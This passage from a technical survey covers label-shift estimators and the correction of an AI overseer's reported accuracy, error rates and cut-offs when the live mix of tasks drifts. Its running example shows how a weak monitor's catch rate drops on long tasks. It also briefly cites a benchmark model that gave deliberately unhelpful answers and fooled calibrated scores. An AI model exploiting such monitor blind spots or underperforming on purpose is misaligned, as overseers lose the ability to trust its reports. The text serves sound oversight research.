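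Lipton and colleagues observed that high-dimensional features cause trouble for this method, and argued for using a classifier's output instead. Suppose an embedding has 1,000 uncorrelated entries, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each situation, and the true averages for routine and long queries are a distance of 3 apart. With 800 routine and 200 long reference queries, matching the plain averages gives an estimate of about 44% long queries when the true share is 60%. With 100 entries, the estimate would be about 57%. Sampling noise in the reference averages makes the two situations look further apart than they are and pulls the estimate towards the old mix of 20%. With the 44% estimate, the developer would predict an accuracy of 84% for the overseer instead of 80%. Leaving each query's similarity to itself out of the averages removes this bias but not the noise.

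A classifier avoids most of this by finding the few directions that separate the situations and discarding the rest. KDEy, a method by Moreo and colleagues that Damke and Hüllermeier build on, uses a kernel to smooth the distributions of a classifier's scores, then matches them. One version chooses the mix that maximises the likelihood of the live scores. KDEy measures on the reference set how the scores are distributed in each situation, so unlike EM, it doesn't assume the scores are accurate probabilities.

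### Choosing the bandwidth

A bandwidth that is too small makes each query resemble only itself, and one that is too large makes all queries look alike. Suppose a single feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of two situations, and the two averages are 3 apart. Dussap and colleagues' Δ is then about 0.06 for a bandwidth of 0.1, 0.48 for a bandwidth of 1.4, and 0.04 for a bandwidth of 10. They recommend choosing the bandwidth with the largest Δ, which requires only reference data.

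Iyer and colleagues doubted that an error bound alone would select a good kernel, because a bound has to cover the worst case. They combined several kernels and chose the weights using two criteria. The first, derived from the bound, favoured kernels that separate the classes. For the second, they resampled the labelled data into 110 artificial live sets with known mixes, and favoured kernels for which the true mix fitted better than wrong ones. Using both criteria was more accurate overall than using either alone, and reduced the error by up to 40% compared with a single kernel. A developer can use the second idea with any estimator by building test sets with 5%, 30% or 60% long tasks and checking which settings recover those shares.

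Their largest data set was 6.4 million YouTube comments, each described by its length and the frequencies of 1,000 words, and the task was to estimate the share of spam. Learning the kernel cut the error by up to a third. Both kernel methods beat a rival method based on density ratios on the other five two-class data sets, but at least one of them did not on this one. This result is weak evidence about text in general, but it is consistent with the difficulty with high dimensions.

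### What it costs

The quadratic problem itself is tiny. Nearly all the computation goes into the similarities, because the exact method compares every reference query with every other query, reference or live. With n reference and m live queries, the number of similarities grows as n(n + m), which is 20 billion for 100,000 of each. Kernel methods that also solve a system of equations with one unknown per reference example, as kernel logistic regression can, scale worse because the time for an exact solution grows with the cube of n.

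Random Fourier features reduce the computation. The developer draws D random directions ωⱼ and offsets bⱼ, and represents each query by the D numbers √(2/D) cos(ωⱼ·x + bⱼ). With suitable random draws, the inner product of two such lists approximates the Gaussian kernel, and the approximation improves as D grows. The amount of computation falls to about D(n + m), so 1,000 random features would replace the 20 billion similarities with 200 million feature values. On data sets of five million points with five features each, Dussap and colleagues solved the problem this way in under a second, while the exact method took almost two minutes.

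The random-feature approximation also lets a developer delete the original reference queries, which is convenient when they contain users' private work. Exact matching needs those queries every time a new batch arrives, but with random features the developer only has to keep one list of D averages for each situation. These averages work only for the kernel that produced them, so changing the bandwidth after deleting the queries would mean collecting a new reference set.

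## How the three estimators compare on the same data

Researchers usually compare these estimators on a shift they create. They train a classifier on labelled images, then resample the test images to give each class a chosen share. Because they know the true shift weights, they can measure each estimate's mean squared error. They often draw the new shares at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α sets how uneven the shares are. In an example from *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, α = 0.1 gave one of ten classes 44% of the images and six classes less than 1% each, while α = 10 gave every class between 6% and 13%.

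Resampling can't change what the images in a class look like, so label shift holds exactly in these tests. The rankings are only indirect evidence about overseers, because an overseer's situations are kinds of query rather than image classes, and the queries within each kind may change along with that kind's share.

### BBSE against kernel matching

Lipton and colleagues compared BBSE with Zhang and colleagues' 2013 kernel method on MNIST digits, with α set to 0.1, 1 and 10. For BBSE, they trained a small neural network on half of the labelled images and used the other half to estimate the weights. The kernel method compared the images directly. They ran BBSE 20 times in each setting, but the kernel method was so slow that they ran it only five times. BBSE's error fell faster than the kernel method's as the number of images grew. The kernel code could handle at most about 8,000 images, because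 it inverted a matrix with one row for every image.

The limit of 8,000 comes from that code, and the faster kernel methods described earlier avoid it. The difference in accuracy is harder to dismiss, because an image has hundreds of pixels and averages over many features are noisy.

BBSE lost its advantage when the data set was extremely small, because splitting the data left too little to train the classifier. A developer who already has a situation classifier avoids this problem.

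### EM against BBSE and RLLS

Alexandari and colleagues tested EM, BBSE and RLLS with several calibration methods. On CIFAR-10 they ran 100 trials in each setting, using ten separately trained networks. With 2,000 labelled images, 2,000 unlabelled ones and severe shifts (α = 0.1), uncalibrated EM had a median error of 0.0105, compared with 0.0031 for BBSE with soft scores. Bias-corrected temperature scaling reduced EM's error to 0.0004 but barely changed BBSE's, which was 0.0029. With mild shifts (α = 10), the errors after calibration were similar, at 0.0016 for EM and 0.0018 for BBSE.

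The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With severe shifts and 7,000 images in each sample, RLLS beat EM by 0.34 to 1.80 before calibration, and EM beat RLLS by 0.11 to 0.27 after bias correction. But with mild shifts and 10,000 images, RLLS was slightly better even after bias correction, at 0.073 against 0.088, probably because its shrinkage helps when little has changed.

The test on retina photographs used an amount of data closer to what a developer might have, with only 500 labelled images in the smallest runs. Each photograph had one of five grades for diabetic eye disease. When the share of healthy eyes fell from 73% to 50%, the mean squared errors in the estimated weights after bias correction were 0.40 for EM, 0.87 for RLLS and 1.40 for BBSE. EM had the lowest error, but its estimates were still poor. Its typical error was about 0.6, while the true weights were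 about 0.7 for healthy eyes and 1.9 for each grade of disease. The four disease grades had only about 34 labelled images each on average.

The retina test also shows that EM can fail badly. Correcting the classifier's predictions made them about 65 percentage points less accurate when the classifier was calibrated with temperature scaling alone and the formula used counted reference shares instead of average scores. With bias correction, EM improved accuracy by about four points whether the formula used counted shares or average scores.

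### Why EM tends to win

Garg and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and artificial data, with 100 simulated data sets for each size of shift. EM with bias-corrected scores had the lowest error throughout, with a mean squared error two to ten times lower, depending on the shift. The advantage comes from the finer scores, since EM did no better than BBSE when it had only hard labels.

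Their artificial data can show why the advantage grows with the shift. The two classes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 2 apart, so the best hard label is right 84% of the time. If both classes are equally common among the live cases, using exact scores instead of hard labels improves the estimate about as much as having 20% more live cases. If one class has shrunk to 1%, the improvement is like having nearly five times as many. Hard labels then put 16% of the common class into the rare one, where these mistakes far outnumber the real members. The most extreme scores on the rare class's side still come mainly from real members, so they carry information about how many there are. In the running example neither situation is rare, so the gain from finer scores would be modest.

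Garg and colleagues also grouped the scores into bins, and the error fell as they added bins. They had exact probabilities for this test, though. They warn that with a fixed number of labelled examples, more bins could lead to overfitting and worse calibration.

### The gains from incremental updates

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* tests LEIP, the one-pass variant of EM, using many more unlabelled images than labelled ones, a useful feature for oversight. It reports averages over 50 simulated shifts, with 500 to 4,000 labelled images and test pools of 30,000 for CIFAR-10 and 40,000 for MNIST.

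With 500 labelled digits, severe shifts and bias-corrected temperature scaling, the error was 0.0101 for RLLS, 0.0014 for EM and 0.0010 for LEIP. With temperature scaling alone, RLLS was best at 0.0095, while EM and LEIP were both at about 0.014. Across both image collections, LEIP's error was 6% to 71% lower than EM's in all 36 settings where the calibration included class constants. On MNIST with temperature scaling alone, LEIP was worse than EM in all nine settings.

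### Evidence from text and language models

*Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis* (Moreo, González and del Coz, 2026) compared six estimators on 42 data sets. These included 11 collections of tweets labelled by sentiment and the text data from LeQua, a competition in estimating class shares. The text classifiers were logistic regressions, which are simpler than language models but usually give well-calibrated probabilities. On text, the average rank for error in the shares was 4.1 for BBSE, 2.3 for EM and 1.9 for KDEy, which fits kernel densities to a classifier's scores. For error in the shift weights, EM and KDEy tied at 2.1.

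Moreo and colleagues developed KDEy themselves. Their earlier paper, *Kernel Density Estimation for Multiclass Quantification* (2024), also found that KDEy beat EM in most cases. In both papers the kernels act on classifier scores, so these results don't show that kernel matching works on raw text or embeddings.

A soft confusion matrix can also do well. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021), the soft-matrix method was almost unaffected when the total absolute change in the shares was 0.5 or more, a range that includes the running example's change of 0.8. On one data set, the soft matrix had an error of 0.073, compared with 0.082 for EM and 0.113 for the hard matrix. On another, EM had the lowest error at 0.196, compared with 0.236 for the soft matrix and 0.360 for the hard one.

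Calibration can also make EM's estimates worse. EM did much better on the LeQua data in the 2024 KDEy paper than in the competition itself, where the organisers had first recalibrated the logistic regression. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) found that a recalibration method designed for covariate shift made EM extremely unstable. A developer should therefore check on held-out cases that recalibration has improved the scores.

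The confusion matrix method gave better uncertainty estimates before adjustment. Moreo and colleagues computed Bayesian 95% intervals for every share and measured how far their actual coverage was from 95%. The average gap was 4.4 percentage points for the matrix method, 7.3 for KDEy and 10.9 for EM, although the matrix intervals were the widest. Adjusting the intervals on validation data reduced the gap to 3.1 for KDEy and 6.0 for EM but increased it to 7.1 for the matrix method. This adjustment needs enough labelled cases to build realistic test samples.

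Less evidence comes from language models. Moreo used BERT and two related models to classify reviews, but only in tests of covariate shift. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the two-class matrix formula to a language-model judge, but it estimates how many answers are right rather than which situations they come from. Fiedler notes that a weak judge makes this correction unstable, just as a weak situation classifier does. The formula divides by the catch rate plus the pass rate minus one, which is 0.90 for the running example's overseer on routine questions but only 0.40 on long tasks.

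The reference data in these tests can also be unrealistically balanced. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* notes that researchers have rarely examined how imbalanced reference data affects the estimates and have mostly used fairly small data sets. In the running example, routine questions outnumber long tasks by four to one.

### The estimators side by side

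The kernel column describes matching on raw features or embeddings. The contamination row is based on the theory and separate experiments in earlier sections, because the comparisons above did not include queries from unknown situations.

| | Confusion matrix (BBSE, RLLS) | EM | Kernel matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Labelled reference queries and a classifier's labels or scores | A classifier's scores, plus labelled reference queries to calibrate them | Labelled reference queries and a set of features; no classifier |
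| Key assumption besides label shift | Invertible confusion matrix | Calibrated scores that distinguish the situations | Features whose averages distinguish the situations |
| Small samples | Noisy; RLLS reduces the noise by shrinking towards the old mix | Often the most accurate after bias correction, but calibration is noisy too | Noise in high-dimensional averages can pull the estimate towards the old mix |
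| Many situations | Many error rates to estimate; RLLS helps | Best on CIFAR-100 under severe shift, slightly behind RLLS under mild shift | Harder as more averages come close together |
| Poor calibration | Little effect | Potentially large bias | No effect |
| Contamination | Stray queries distort the known shares | Stray queries distort the known shares, within a proven bound | The soft version with a Gaussian kernel can leave unfamiliar queries unassigned |
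| Cost | One pass over the outputs and a small matrix problem | Repeated passes over the scores | Every reference query against every other query, or one pass with random features |

### Choosing with a few hundred labelled cases

Suppose people have labelled 300 reference cases, 240 routine tasks and 60 long ones, and live queries are plentiful. The developer should use an existing situation classifier, such as a prompted language model, so that none of the 300 cases is needed to train one. The long tasks are too few to divide further, since five subtypes would have only about 12 cases each.

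The confusion-matrix method is a sensible one to try first. It doesn't need calibrated scores, and if it gives an impossible share, such as a negative one, something may be wrong. With the running example's classifier, the estimated live share of long tasks would have a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, nearly all of it from the 60 long reference cases.

If the classifier also gives graded scores, the developer should run EM on them after bias-corrected scaling. With two situations, the scaling requires fitting only two numbers, and 300 cases are enough for that. If the EM and matrix estimates agree, EM's is probably more precise. If they differ noticeably, like the 54% and 60% in the earlier example of overconfident scores, the matrix estimate is safer to use until the developer has checked the calibration. If the classifier gives only hard labels, EM adds nothing to the matrix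 estimate. Soft kernel matching is worth adding if the developer suspects that some queries belong to no known situation. LEIP needs a more accurate classifier than this one.

However, the choice of estimator matters less here than the choice of which cases to label. The estimate of the overseer's accuracy on long tasks also comes from the same 60 long tasks, and it has a standard error of about 5.9 points. As a result, the overseer's estimated live accuracy has a standard error of about 3.8 points, and knowing the live mix perfectly would reduce it only to 3.6. Labelling 150 cases from each situation instead would reduce this standard error to about 2.5.

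## Correcting verdicts, thresholds and reported error rates

Once a developer has estimated the live mix, the simplest repair is to leave the overseer unchanged and correct the figures calculated from its verdicts. In the running example, reweighting the reference cases lowered the measured accuracy from 90% to the true live figure of 80%. The same weights correct any other average over the reference set, such as the overseer's catch rate.

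### The price in precision

A weighted average is noisier than a plain one because a few heavy cases carry much of the total. The usual summary is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

Suppose the reference set has 1,000 cases, of which 200 are long tasks with a weight of 3 each and 800 have a weight of 0.5. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,000, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,000 = 500, half the number of cases labelled. If long tasks had made up only 2% of the reference set, each would have a weight of 30, and the effective sample size would be about 55.

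The formula uses only the weights, so it is a rough guide. Here it overstates the precision of the estimate, because the overseer's results vary most on the heavily weighted cases. The standard error of the accuracy estimate rises from 0.9 points to 2.0, the same as labelling about 410 randomly chosen live cases would give. Adding uncertainty about the mix, using the standard error of 3.4 points found earlier for the share of long tasks, raises the total only to about 2.1.

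A large effective sample size doesn't show that the reference cases resemble the live ones. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried to score language models using answers that a different model had already written, weighting each answer by how much more likely the new model was to produce it. With the raw weights, the effective sample size was below 1% for all the models that really differed from the old one. Smoothing the weights raised it above 80%, but the resulting estimates ranked pairs of models correctly only 47% of the time, about what chance would give. The old model had rarely written the kinds of answer that the new ones typically gave, and the probabilities used to compute the weights were also unreliable. In the running example, the effective sample size would still be 500 if every long task in the reference set had 20 steps and every live one had 80.

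### Correcting the rate of wrong answers

Developers often want to know what share of the stronger model's answers are wrong, and the overseer's flag rate is a poor estimate of it. The overseer flags 14% of routine answers when 10% are wrong, and 30% of long ones when 50% are wrong. The Rogan–Gladen correction, the 1978 adjustment for screening tests mentioned earlier, removes both errors:

share wrong = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

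For routine questions this gives (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 10%, and for long tasks it gives (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 50%. This is the same two-class confusion-matrix estimate as before, with the correct verdict as the label and the overseer as the classifier.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies the formula to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval. Write f for the share flagged among n live queries, c for the catch rate, a for the false-alarm rate and π for the corrected share. The error rates come from m₁ wrong and m₀ right reference answers. The variance is then approximately

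[ f(1 − f)/n + π² c(1 − c)/m₁ + (1 − π)² a(1 − a)/m₀ ] / (c − a)².

To compute the interval, the developer adds one success and one failure to the counts used to estimate each error rate, which helps when samples are small. In simulations with 1,000 test cases and 200 labelled ones, the interval contained the true value about 95% of the time at every level of accuracy. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few levels where the judge's two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out.

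Only the first term shrinks as live queries accumulate, and the denominator magnifies all three. Suppose the reference set contains 100 right and 100 wrong answers to long tasks. Even with unlimited live queries, the corrected share of wrong long answers has a standard error of 7.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 64%. The corresponding standard error for routine questions is under one point. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) used the same correction to audit authoritarian attitudes in language models and included the uncertainty in the judges' error rates. One model's corrected rate on open-ended survey questions was 52%, with an interval from 33% to 100%.

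### Where to spend human labels

A developer who can choose the reference cases can narrow the interval by balancing right and wrong answers well. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives a rule for judges that are accurate on both:

wrong cases / right cases ≈ (share flagged / share passed) × √(miss rate / false-alarm rate).

It suggests labelling ten cases of each kind first to estimate the error rates. For routine questions, the rule then gives about one wrong answer for every six right ones. For long tasks it gives roughly equal numbers, but the overseer misses half the wrong answers in those tasks, so the rule's assumption fails. Minimising the variance directly gives five wrong answers for every three right ones. That narrows the interval by only about 3%, so the exact split matters little. Finding enough wrong answers is harder, because nobody knows which answers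 are wrong before labelling them.

With a weak overseer, it may be better to skip the correction and have people label a random sample of live answers. If a judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, the correction can beat direct labelling only when that accuracy is above about 85%, even with unlimited live queries. The overseer passes this test on routine questions, where the correction needs about a third fewer labels than direct labelling. On long tasks, the correction needs more than four times as many labels as direct labelling. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, none of seven current judges passed the test on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4.1-mini passed it on an easier benchmark.

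Correcting a good judge's scores with too few labels can make the resulting ranking worse. When GPT-4.1 judged six models from Chatbot Arena, its raw scores recovered the full human ranking in 86% of random splits, but the corrected scores did so in only 46%. With four times as many labels, the corrected scores recovered the ranking in 75% of splits, compared with 61% for the raw scores.

### Which correction survives a change in the share of wrong answers

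Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a large set of machine verdicts with a small set of human ones. It takes the average verdict on the live cases and adds the average of truth minus verdict in the reference set. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, in large samples, this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate whenever the reference and live cases come from the same distribution and the judge is imperfect. A tuned version is better still. On Chatbot Arena comparisons with roughly 40 to 50 human labels each, its 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, while Rogan–Gladen's were 76 to 96.

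This ranking can reverse when the distributions differ. In a simulation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a judge recognised a fixed 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Half of the test answers were right, while the share of right answers in the reference set varied from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, but the rival estimates were biased whenever the two shares differed. If 75% of the reference answers were right, prediction-powered inference would estimate that 60% of the test answers were right, instead of 50%. A third method multiplies each verdict's frequency in the test set by how often answers with that verdict were right in the reference set, then adds the results. It would give 66%.

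Landesberg and Narayan reply that a pass-or-fail correction wastes information. They instead fit a rising step function from the judge's numerical score to the human label, optionally accounting for other features such as answer length. On 9,999 Chatbot Arena pairs, with the same number of human labels for each method, their intervals were nine times narrower than Rogan–Gladen's, even when Rogan–Gladen used the best cut-off they could find. If human labels are the main source of noise, Rogan–Gladen would need roughly 80 times as many labels to match that precision.

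However, the advantage of continuous calibration depends on the reference set having the right share of each outcome. When Landesberg and Narayan changed the share of pairs won by the first answer from about 51% to 30% in the reference data alone, its estimate came out 14 points too low, and at 70% it was 14 points too high. The average bias of Rogan–Gladen stayed below one point. Continuous calibration therefore makes much better use of the labels if the developer can sample the reference set from live traffic, but it is riskier than Rogan–Gladen when the reference set is old and the mix has changed.

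Their safeguard is an audit of each new model or period. Someone labels 50 to 200 fresh cases, and the developer checks whether the calibrated scores are right on average. In their main benchmark, three models passed the audit and a fourth failed. The fourth gave deliberately unhelpful answers, and the calibrated scores overstated its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. They recommend not reporting a figure when this check fails. In the running example, calibrating the verdicts on the reference set would put the live share of wrong answers at 22% instead of 34%, and labelling 100 live answers would reveal the problem about five times in six.

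### The trap in pooled error rates

Rogan–Gladen's robustness in these tests comes from an assumption built into them, that the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate stay the same when the share of wrong answers changes. A change in the mix of situations breaks this assumption, as the running example showed when the overall catch rate fell from 70% to 55%. In that example, 34% of live answers are wrong and the overseer flags 23.6%. Its pooled rates on the reference set are a catch rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5.6%, so the corrected share is

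(0.236 − 0.056) / (0.70 − 0.056) = 28%.

The correction removes less than half of the error because it still uses the rates from the old mix.

| Method | Estimated share of live answers that are wrong | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate, uncorrected | 23.6% | Nothing, but the two kinds of mistake must cancel |
| Reference error rate for each verdict | 22.3% | Share of wrong answers among those flagged and among those passed |
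| Prediction-powered inference | 24.4% | Average gap between verdict and truth |
| Rogan–Gladen, pooled | 27.9% | Overall catch and false-alarm rates |
| Rogan–Gladen, by situation | 34.0% | Catch and false-alarm rates within each situation |

The pooled estimate also looks more precise than it is. With 1,000 reference cases and many live queries, its 95% interval runs from about 25% to 31%, which excludes the true value. Correcting by situation gives a wider interval, from about 25% to 43%, which better reflects the uncertainty because nearly all the information about long tasks comes from 200 cases judged by an overseer that is poor at them.

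*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* acknowledges the problem and suggests the same remedy for short and long answers: estimate error rates separately for each group, correct each group's result, then combine the results. The running example needs one more step because the situation classifier makes mistakes. If the developer treated every query labelled "long" as a long task, the result would be 31%. Each label covers a mixture of long and routine tasks, so the flag rates for the two labels are closer together than the true rates for the two kinds of task.

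Inverting the confusion matrix on just the flagged queries solves this, provided the classifier's mistakes within a situation don't depend on the overseer's verdict. Flagged queries make up 23.6% of live traffic, and those labelled "long" make up 15.0%. Flagged long tasks are therefore (0.150 − 0.10 × 0.236) / 0.70 = 18% of traffic. Dividing by the 60% share of long tasks gives their true flag rate of 30%, which the Rogan–Gladen formula converts to an error rate of 50%. The same steps give an error rate of 10% for routine questions, so the overall error rate is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 34%.

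A developer could also ignore the live verdicts and reweight the human labels in the reference set. This also gives 34%, with a standard error of about 2.2 points instead of 4.4, but it assumes that long tasks still go wrong half the time. If a new release of the stronger model had cut that to 30%, the reweighted labels would still give 34%. The correction by situation would give the correct new figure, 22%, but only if the overseer still caught half of the new model's mistakes. A later section covers judges whose error rates change from one model to the next.

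### An overseer that flags nothing

The correction works only if the overseer flags wrong answers at a different rate from right ones. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports a case where the two rates were the same. A language model judged the conversations of an agent that takes food and drink orders, and an automated gate was supposed to fail the bad ones. The gate failed none of 100 conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. With no flags, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is zero or negative, so the estimated share of defective conversations can't be above zero.

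Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate that flags nothing gives no information about the true defect rate. That is right for this gate, because it failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, and did not use the judge's quality scores. Its catch rate and false-alarm rate for these defects were both zero, so it would have flagged nothing at any defect rate, and the denominator of the correction, which is the difference between the two rates, was also zero. If the gate had caught a fifth of defects, as the paper's title suggests the whole system did, the chance of missing all 23 would have been under 1%, and the lack of flags would have been decent evidence that defects were rare.

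In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but none of these notes reached the gate. A developer in this position should treat the notes as the verdicts and measure their error rates, because no formula can recover the information in them from the gate's output.

### Reweighting scores and moving cut-offs

So far the corrections have changed averages. A developer may also want to change individual verdicts, which requires an overseer that gives a probability instead of a bare pass or flag. If right answers as a group look the same as before, and wrong ones do too, the reweighting formula derived earlier for situations applies to verdicts as well. It multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by the ratio of the two shift weights. When the share of wrong answers rises from 18% to 34%, that ratio is

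(0.34 / 0.18) / (0.66 / 0.82) = 2.35.

The correction raises the odds that an answer is wrong from 0.43 to 1.01, so a probability of 0.30 becomes 0.50. A developer who flags answers that are more likely wrong than right will flag the same ones by either correcting the scores or lowering the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.30.

Here too, a corrected score can be right on average but wrong for each situation. Suppose that 80% of the reference answers with a score of 0.30 are routine, and 20% of those are wrong, while the other 20% are long, and 70% of those are wrong. The average is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30, so the score is calibrated. If the live mix is 40% routine and 60% long, the average becomes 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.50, as the formula predicts. But the chance of being wrong is still 20% for a routine answer with this score and 70% for a long one. Lowering the cut-off for everything would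 flag many more good routine answers. Calibrating the scores separately in each situation would avoid this, and those scores wouldn't need correcting when only the mix changed.

### Cut-offs with a guarantee

Conformal prediction sets a cut-off so that a chosen share of future cases, say 90%, is handled correctly, regardless of the quality of the underlying model. Applied to an overseer, it gives each answer a set of possible verdicts, which may contain "right", "wrong", both or neither. The developer scores each reference case by how unlikely the overseer considered its true verdict, and uses roughly the 90th percentile of these scores as the cut-off. The set for a live answer contains every verdict that scores below the cut-off. If the live cases come from the same distribution as the reference cases, the set includes the correct verdict at least 90% of the time.

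A new mix breaks the guarantee. If the sets contain the correct verdict for 96% of routine questions and 66% of long tasks, they cover 90% of the reference mix but only 78% of the live one. Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, fix this by taking the percentile of a weighted distribution,

cut-off = (1 − α) quantile of Σ q(z) F̂(z),

where F̂(z) is the distribution of reference scores in situation z and α is the allowed share of misses. Each reference case counts for q(z)/n(z), where n(z) is the number of reference cases in its situation. With 800 routine questions and 200 long tasks, one long task counts as much as six routine questions. The developer needs the live shares but doesn't need to know which situation any particular live query belongs to.

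If behaviour within each situation hasn't changed, they prove that coverage is at least

1 − α − max q(z)/n(z).

The last term is 0.6/200 = 0.3 points in the example, so coverage is at least 89.7%. With the smaller reference set of 240 routine questions and 60 long tasks, it would be at least 89%. Estimating the live shares by counting situations in a separate sample of m queries can lower coverage by at most about 1/(m + 1) more. That result assumes someone can see the situations, but here a classifier has to guess them. An error in the estimated mix can lower coverage by up to the size of the error, so estimating 55% long tasks instead of 60% could lower it by as much as 5 points.

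The method also handles a known situation with no reference cases, by treating all of that situation's scores as infinite. If the situation makes up more than a share α of live queries, the cut-off becomes infinite, so every set contains both verdicts and every answer needs human review.

### A guarantee about the wrong thing

A 90% coverage guarantee for all answers is weaker for the wrong ones, because all the misses could fall on them. If wrong answers are a share π of the total and the allowed miss rate is α, the guaranteed coverage of wrong answers is 1 − α/π. With 34% wrong answers and α = 0.10, this is 71%. It would be 44% on the reference mix, where wrong answers are rarer.

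Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how this can go wrong in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*. They took models that predict whether lung cancer patients will die within two years and applied them to a new group of 123 patients, of whom 23% died in that time. The system released a patient without human review only when the prediction set contained "survives" alone. One model initially sent every patient to review. Adjusting its scores to the lower death rate in the new group cut the review rate to 42.5%, but the system then released 39% of the patients who went on to die. Overall coverage did not reveal the problem, since it only fell from 91.7% to 91.0%.

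Survivors outnumbered deaths by more than three to one, so the single cut-off mostly reflected survivors' scores. An overseer could fail in the same way if its traffic moved back towards routine questions. The correction would lower its estimated probabilities of error, so more answers, including wrong ones, would pass without review.

Separate cut-offs for the two outcomes reduced the share of deaths released to 1.7%, but only by sending 95.6% of patients to review. The method needs at least nine labelled deaths to set a cut-off for a 10% miss rate, and with 31 calibration patients there were usually fewer. A developer who wants to miss at most 1% of wrong answers would need at least 99 labelled wrong answers. The running example's 1,000 reference cases include 100 wrong answers to long tasks, just enough to set a separate cut-off for them.

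A conformal method designed for label shift didn't solve the problem. For one model it sent every patient to review, and for the other it released 84.5% of the patients who died. These results come from one small set of past patients, so the percentages won't carry over to other systems. But the audit is easy to copy. It measures the share of truly wrong answers that the overseer lets through, instead of relying on average coverage or the amount of review saved.

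### What moving a cut-off can achieve on long tasks

Reweighting changes estimates and cut-offs, but it doesn't help the overseer tell right answers from wrong ones on long tasks. Suppose its scores for right and wrong answers to long tasks follow two bell curves of equal width. If it catches 50% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 10% of right ones, the centres of the curves are about 1.3 standard deviations apart. If the developer lowers the cut-off to catch 80% of wrong answers, the overseer also flags 33% of right ones. The best possible cut-off raises accuracy on long tasks from 70% to only 74%.

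On the reference mix, about one in fifteen of the answers that passed was wrong. To make passed answers on long tasks equally reliable, the overseer would have to flag about 92% of long tasks for people to check, including about 85% of those answered correctly.

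## Training a stronger model on weak labels from a different mix

If a developer trains a stronger model on the overseer's verdicts, that model can learn the overseer's mistakes, and correcting the reported figures afterwards won't remove them. Both the mix the overseer learned from and the mix it labels then matter. In the running example, the share of long tasks rises from 20% in the overseer's training data to 60% in the live queries, which lowers the accuracy of its labels from 90% to 80%.

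A developer could bring the two mixes closer by reweighting either training set. Retraining the overseer on the reference set, with routine questions weighted by 0.5 and long tasks by 3, would move its training data towards the live mix. Weighting the live queries by 2 for routine questions and 1/3 for long tasks would instead move the student's training data towards the reference mix.

### How the two mixes enter the student's error

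*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, by Liu, Dong and Lei, works out how much each mix matters. They divide the data into a majority group and a minority group. In one of their examples, a model has to tell cows from camels. Most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts, and the minority group contains the animals with unusual backgrounds. The background is a spurious clue because it usually matches the right answer but doesn't determine it. The minority share is η_ℓ in the labelled data the teacher learns from, η_u in the data the teacher labels for the student, and η_t in the test data.

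Both models are linear regressions on features from pretrained networks. Core features determine the answer in the same way in both groups, while group features only show which group an example belongs to. In the teacher, the effect of each core feature can depend on the group features. In the right answer it never does, so the teacher has extra coefficients to estimate. The student has fewer of these extra coefficients. Both models could represent the right answer exactly, so all the teacher's errors come from learning from a limited number of noisy labels.

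For large data sets, the expected squared error beyond unavoidable noise is

teacher: σ_y² γ [ p_T + (η_t − η_ℓ)² ‖μ_T‖² / σ_ξ² ]

student: σ_y² γ [ p_TS + ‖(η_u − η_ℓ) μ_T + (η_t − η_u) Ξ μ_S‖² / σ_ξ² ] + ε.

The factor in front is the same for both models: the noise in the correct labels, σ_y², times the number of core features per labelled example, γ. The first term in each bracket measures how much that noise adds to the error. For the teacher, p_T is one plus the number of group features it uses. For the student, p_TS is one plus a measure of how much its group features overlap with the teacher's, and p_TS never exceeds p_T. The student can copy only the errors that its own features can represent, and the rest average out.

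The second term in each bracket is the error added by changing the mix. The vectors μ_T and μ_S are the gaps between the two groups' average features in the teacher and the student, σ_ξ² is the spread within a group, and Ξ measures how the two sets of group features align. A fitted line is most reliable near the average of its data, and its error grows with the squared distance from that average. Changing the minority share moves the average, so the teacher's error grows with (η_t − η_ℓ)². The student inherits the teacher's error on the mix it labelled, and has further error from the change between that mix and the test mix. The last term, ε, shrinks towards zero as the teacher labels more examples.

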